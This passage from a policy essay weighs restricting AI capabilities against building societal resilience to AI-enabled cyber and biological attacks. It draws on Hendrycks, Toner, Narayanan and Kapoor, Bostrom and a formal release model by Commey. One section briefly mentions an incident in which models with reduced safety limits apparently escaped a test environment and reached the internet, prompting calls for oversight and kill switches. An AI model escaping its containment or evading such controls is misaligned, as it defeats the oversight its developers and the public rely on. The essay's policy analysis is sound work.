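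Anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the buyer claimed. The chips could also determine their own location and stop working in a forbidden country. Developers would protect their model weights from terrorists and their own staff, and governments would agree to ban the release of any open-weight model as capable as an expert virologist. Hosted models would have filters and refusals, with fewer restrictions for customers who proved their identity and need. The law would presume that a developer was partly responsible if somebody used its model to cause great harm.

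Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect their plan to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. They think trying to do so could take years and would drive away the Chinese researchers on whom American AI companies depend. They would let a dual-use technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic. They call the cases in between debatable.

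Their best argument is that engineered pathogens and attacks on power or water systems belong in the catastrophic group. A cure takes far longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. An attacker needs only one weakness that defenders haven't fixed, and the operator of a power grid may leave software unpatched for years because it can't interrupt the service or because the software's developer no longer exists.

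Critics reply that enforcement would require a global surveillance state. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls that nonsense, since the United States already restricts exports of AI chips and tightening the rules would be "a deeply ordinary and obviously wise policy". That is a fair description of the present controls, but the critics are worried about what enforcement would require later.

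The comparison between chips and uranium is the weakest part of the case. Hendrycks and colleagues support it with a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This suggests that a developer with more computing power gets a better model. But the computing power needed for a particular skill can still fall, and Ho and colleagues estimated that it falls about sixfold a year.

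### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that lasting restriction is the wrong strategy because the cost of any given AI capability keeps falling. She accepts that AI could soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, and that some people will try.

Toner explains the difference from nuclear weapons by imagining a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

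The same thing can happen with chips. Suppose training a model with some dangerous skill takes 10,000 chips today, and the number needed falls sixfold each year. After four years, it takes about eight. Only a few organisations own 10,000 advanced chips, and their data centres are hard to hide, but eight chips fit in one server. A government that wanted to keep the skill rare would have to monitor more people every year, and Toner expects it would still fail.

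Toner's objection doesn't apply to policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time. Export controls can limit the number of developers able to build a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, even though they can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement.

Her alternative is to make the most of the *adaptation buffer*, which begins when someone can clearly foresee what a capability will allow and ends when it is widely available, including to attackers. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, as does delaying wide availability. If tests gave warning three months before the first model with a certain skill, and open-weight models followed six months after that model, defenders would have nine months.

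Toner suggests defending against cyberattacks by training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into widely used security software and planning for recovery. The suggestions for biology include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. Toner isn't a specialist in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

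Toner admits that fast progress could defeat the strategy. Several threats might arrive at once, or the buffer might be too short to prepare defences. Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking skills of closed ones after four to seven months, and few governments could overhaul the security of their power grids in that time. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking. Moonshot improved Kimi K3 within about three months, which shows how quickly extra training can change a model.

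However, many of the defences on Toner's list don't depend on the details of the threat, so governments can start on them before the buffer begins. Masks bought for one outbreak are useful in the next, and a hospital that learns to install patches within days keeps that ability. The buffer only has to be long enough for the work specific to the new capability.

Toner also supports some restriction, and thinks it is valuable for developers to keep their newest models private for a while. She reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two, so her disagreement with them is fairly small. She disagrees more with Hendrycks and colleagues, whose proposals she reads as an attempt to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely.

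### Resilience and the nuclear comparison

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more opposed to restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they advise policymakers to reject nonproliferation and focus on *resilience*, a society's capacity to cope with harm.

They think that relying on restriction makes a society more fragile, because its safety depends on nobody leaking, stealing or independently building a dangerous model. Restriction would also leave fewer developers in the market, so thousands of products could end up using the same model. An attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

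Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical example is the *fuzzer*, a tool that feeds a program unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that people can't match, and anyone can download one. Defenders used them to make software safer. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society has already adapted to superhuman flaw-finding without extraordinary government action.

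The fuzzing example is reassuring but incomplete, because a fuzzer usually leaves a person to work out how to turn a crash into an attack, and a model such as GLM-5.3 can do that part too. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier changes were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

Their later essay lists three features that make a government's intervention extraordinary: it acts against harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. The order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic had all three, because it responded to a possible misuse, cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and took effect through a private letter. But a law requiring DNA suppliers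 to screen orders would have the first two, and Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening. The list is therefore a guide to how much justification a measure needs, but can't alone determine whether the measure is justified.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company without anyone's help. They add that restrictions are morally satisfying because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. This explanation weakens their own proposal, because relying on resilience leaves hospitals exposed if the government is too disorganised to protect them. They do accept that restricting advanced models may help in the short run.

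In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison for three reasons.

- AI has far more ordinary uses than nuclear technology.
- No ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium.
- The strategic value of AI rises gradually, while even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

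The point about ingredients is the most relevant to misuse, though it holds only to a degree. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that a few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, but they expect smuggling, Chinese competition and better algorithms to erode this control. In their view, export controls give a government time, which it then has to decide how to use.

The idea that small improvements in a model bring small gains is more relevant to competition between states than to terrorism. A slightly better model gives an army a slight advantage, but it could give a terrorist group the one correction it needs to turn a failed experiment into a working weapon.

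Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on existing standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Their alternative includes some strong prevention, since the Food and Drug Administration keeps a new drug off the market until its maker provides evidence that it is safe and effective.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats restriction and adaptation as complements. It compares them to climate policy, in which countries both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. The paper cites an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to such preparation.

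Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company can respond in all three ways without controlling the AI model. It can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details, which is avoidance. It can train them to recognise such emails and let only a few people see the most sensitive files, which is defence. It can also reduce the damage from a successful theft by keeping false documents among the real ones, so that the thief learns less, which is remedy.

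They still want AI companies to release new models in stages, to give society more time to adapt. This seems the most sensible use of restriction when training costs are falling. They note that the computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million, and that two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

This dispute is partly about words. Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend DNA screening as an alternative to restricting AI, but screening is itself a form of prevention, and Hendrycks and colleagues also support it. Both camps therefore support prevention where few legitimate users lose anything. They disagree about restricting models and chips, which have far more legitimate users.

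### Oversight of developers and agreements between governments

Schneier called control futile because of the OpenAI incident, but other people responded to it by demanding more control. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues for stronger federal oversight in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026). Siskind points out that people reduced the models' safety limits, designed the closed environment and provided the tool through which the models reached the internet. An outside reviewer could have examined each of those decisions. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu, calls for one of the measures that Schneier considers futile.

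Siskind has a strong case because the models in the incident had not spread. The US government can inspect an American company's test environment without recalling any copies or persuading another country to cooperate. A kill switch could also work while a model runs on its developer's servers. This oversight targets frontier models, so Toner's argument about falling costs doesn't count against it. But it would do little to stop a criminal who already has GLM-5.3.

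International agreements could answer Schneier's objection that most controls apply only nationally. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese specialists on what their governments could do together. Kyle Chan proposes common limits on how much models help with hacking and with chemical and biological weapons. Without them, people refused by one country's models could use the other's. Chan also wants the governments to share information about attempted misuse and set up an emergency hotline, which could help if an attacker in one country made an attack appear to come from the other.

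Both governments have an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists, and their companies develop most of the leading models. But users can remove refusals from open-weight models, so an agreement on those models would have to cover whether to publish them. That could be difficult, since Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, argues against broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities and prefers to start with small technical exchanges.

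Michael O'Hanlon adds that AI and biology would be harder for inspectors to monitor than nuclear weapons, because computers and biological laboratories don't need large, distinctive buildings. Governments have never agreed on a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to ban open-weight models with expert virology skills looks more achievable than a general ban, because it would affect far fewer users and governments could check compliance by testing the models that companies publish.

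### Why defence differs by field

A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, and automatic updates can deliver a browser fix to millions of computers within days. By contrast, researchers have to design and test a vaccine, factories have to make it, and health workers have to give it to people one by one. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete its trials received authorisation about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, and most people waited longer for a dose.

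Meanwhile the pathogen copies itself. If the number of new infections doubles every five days, it grows over *t* days by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/5)

At that rate, 100 daily infections become 6,400 after a month and about 100 million after 100 days, unless something slows the spread. Masks, tests and isolation can slow it before a vaccine exists. Early detection also helps a great deal, because starting these measures ten days sooner means starting them with a quarter as many daily infections.

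Software can be hard to defend. Project Glasswing left open-source maintainers with a large backlog of flaws to fix, and some industrial systems go unpatched for years.

| Threat | What limits the speed of defence | How the harm grows | What suppliers or developers can restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Writing and installing patches | Malicious code can copy itself across networks | The newest models, for some months |
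| Contagious pathogen | Making and giving vaccines | The pathogen reproduces in its victims | DNA and laboratory services |
| Nerve agent | Getting antidotes to victims in time | The attacker must make more of the agent | Chemical ingredients |
| Nuclear weapon | No reliable shield against a large missile attack | The attacker must make more weapons | Enriched uranium and plutonium |

Restriction also hinders defenders more in some fields than in others. A company that looks for flaws in its own software needs much the same tool as an attacker, so withholding the tool from the public weakens many defenders. Most protection against a pandemic, by contrast, doesn't depend on a model that can design viruses. Withholding such a model would hinder some vaccine research, but it wouldn't affect masks, disease monitoring or existing vaccine factories. Restriction hinders defenders less in biology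 than in cybersecurity, and defence is slower in biology, so the case for restricting a dangerous model is stronger there.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about a threat that no defence could match. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. One ball might stand for a technology that destroys whichever civilisation invents it. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Even if nearly everyone refrained, a few people might be enough to destroy most cities.

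Defence alone struggles with such a threat because it has to succeed every time. If it stops 99% of attacks and each attack is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each attack, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with 10 attacks and 63% with 100. Improving the defence so that it stops 99.9% of attacks lowers the risk from 100 attacks to about 10%. Prevention that cut the number of attacks from 100 to 10 would reduce the risk by almost the same amount.

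Nobody has shown that AI has produced a technology like Bostrom's easy bomb. A highly contagious engineered pathogen comes closest, but an attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill to make one. The remedies Bostrom considers include extremely intrusive surveillance, and Toner fears that permanent restriction would lead to exactly that. Bostrom's worry is a good reason to protect chokepoints such as DNA synthesis before they disappear, but it doesn't justify applying the same restrictions to every capable model.

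### Commey's model of release

Commey's 2026 model, in which each group finds a substitute for a restricted AI model at a constant rate λ, can show whom a restriction delays most. It discounts the future at a rate ρ, which makes a year of access count for less the later it comes. The discounted share of the future in which a group has the capability is

share = λ / (λ + ρ)

In Commey's baseline (ρ = 0.35), sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) have the capability for 73% of the discounted future, while ordinary defenders (λ = 0.70) have it for 67%. Restriction gives sophisticated attackers this kind of advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

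This supports Schneier's complaint that controls deprive defenders of tools, but it doesn't show that release would be better. Restriction can delay attackers as well as defenders, and the benefit of delaying attackers may outweigh the harm of delaying defenders. Restriction also affects opportunistic attackers, who would use a dangerous model if it were easy to get but wouldn't steal one or train their own.

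Immediate release raises each group's chance of having the capability by e^(−λt), the probability that the group would still lack a substitute after *t* years of restriction. Compared with a one-year restriction at the baseline rates, release would add 39 percentage points for sophisticated attackers, 50 for defenders and nearly 100 for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability.

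If an extra percentage point of access for defenders prevents as much harm as an extra point for sophisticated attackers causes, release comes out 11 points ahead before counting opportunistic attackers. Opportunistic attackers gain almost 100 points, so they would cancel that advantage by doing only about a ninth as much harm per point as sophisticated attackers. Nobody can recall the model afterwards, which counts further against release.

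The ranking can also change if defenders find substitutes more easily than attackers do. In Commey's example, attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5. After a year, release would have added 82 points for attackers and only 22 for defenders, so restriction mainly delays attackers, as intended.

A developer can try to help defenders by giving them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Let μ be the rate at which defenders turn access into working protection, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window before public release. The chance that the defenders finish before the attackers get the capability is

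P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes within the window. The fraction in front is the chance that the defenders finish first.

If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, μ is 0.5 and λ is 4. In a one-year window, the defenders finish first only 11% of the time. A longer window would hardly help, because their chance can't exceed μ/(μ + λ), which is also about 11%. If both sides need six months on average, both rates are 2 and the defenders' chance is 49%. The table also shows results for a five-month window, close to the head start of Glasswing's first members.

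| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 49% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 5 months | 41% |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 months | 48% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 5 months | 61% |

When both sides take six months on average and the window lasts five, the defenders' chance is 41%. Making attackers take twice as long raises it to 48%, extending the window to a year raises it to 49%, and halving the defenders' time raises it to 61%. In a short window, spending money on reviewing, writing and installing patches may therefore achieve more than further restriction. But without any restriction there is no window, and the defenders' chance under the formula is zero.

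Commey also compares release policies by adding up their benefits and harms. Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access and then release the weights openly with safeguards. Releasing the safeguarded weights immediately ranks slightly lower, followed by permanent hosted access and then open weights with minimal restrictions. Expert attackers can remove the safeguards, but Commey assumes that the safeguards still deter many opportunistic attackers.

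The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of values, and hosted access was best in 18.3% of them. This share was 2.5% when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. Narrowing the ranges of all the values reduced the overall share to 7.7%, and widening them raised it to 32.3%. The values are only illustrative, so these figures are not probabilities that a policy is right.

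The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, whereas the release of an AI model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro gives both a substitute on the same day. It treats the defenders' work as a single job that is either finished or not, although one hospital may install a patch a year after another.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against basing AI policy on estimated probabilities of catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events from which to calculate them. Commey's rates should be easier to measure. Researchers could record how long defenders take to turn access to a model into an installed patch, or how often a provider's filters block legitimate security work. Measuring the lag between closed and open-weight models is not enough, because the delay varies so much from one attacker to another.

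AI companies hold much of the data needed to compare prevention and defence, but they also have an interest in the result. A company that sells hosted access can profit from restrictions even if they don't delay any attackers. One that publishes its model weights can gain users while other people are harmed by misuse.
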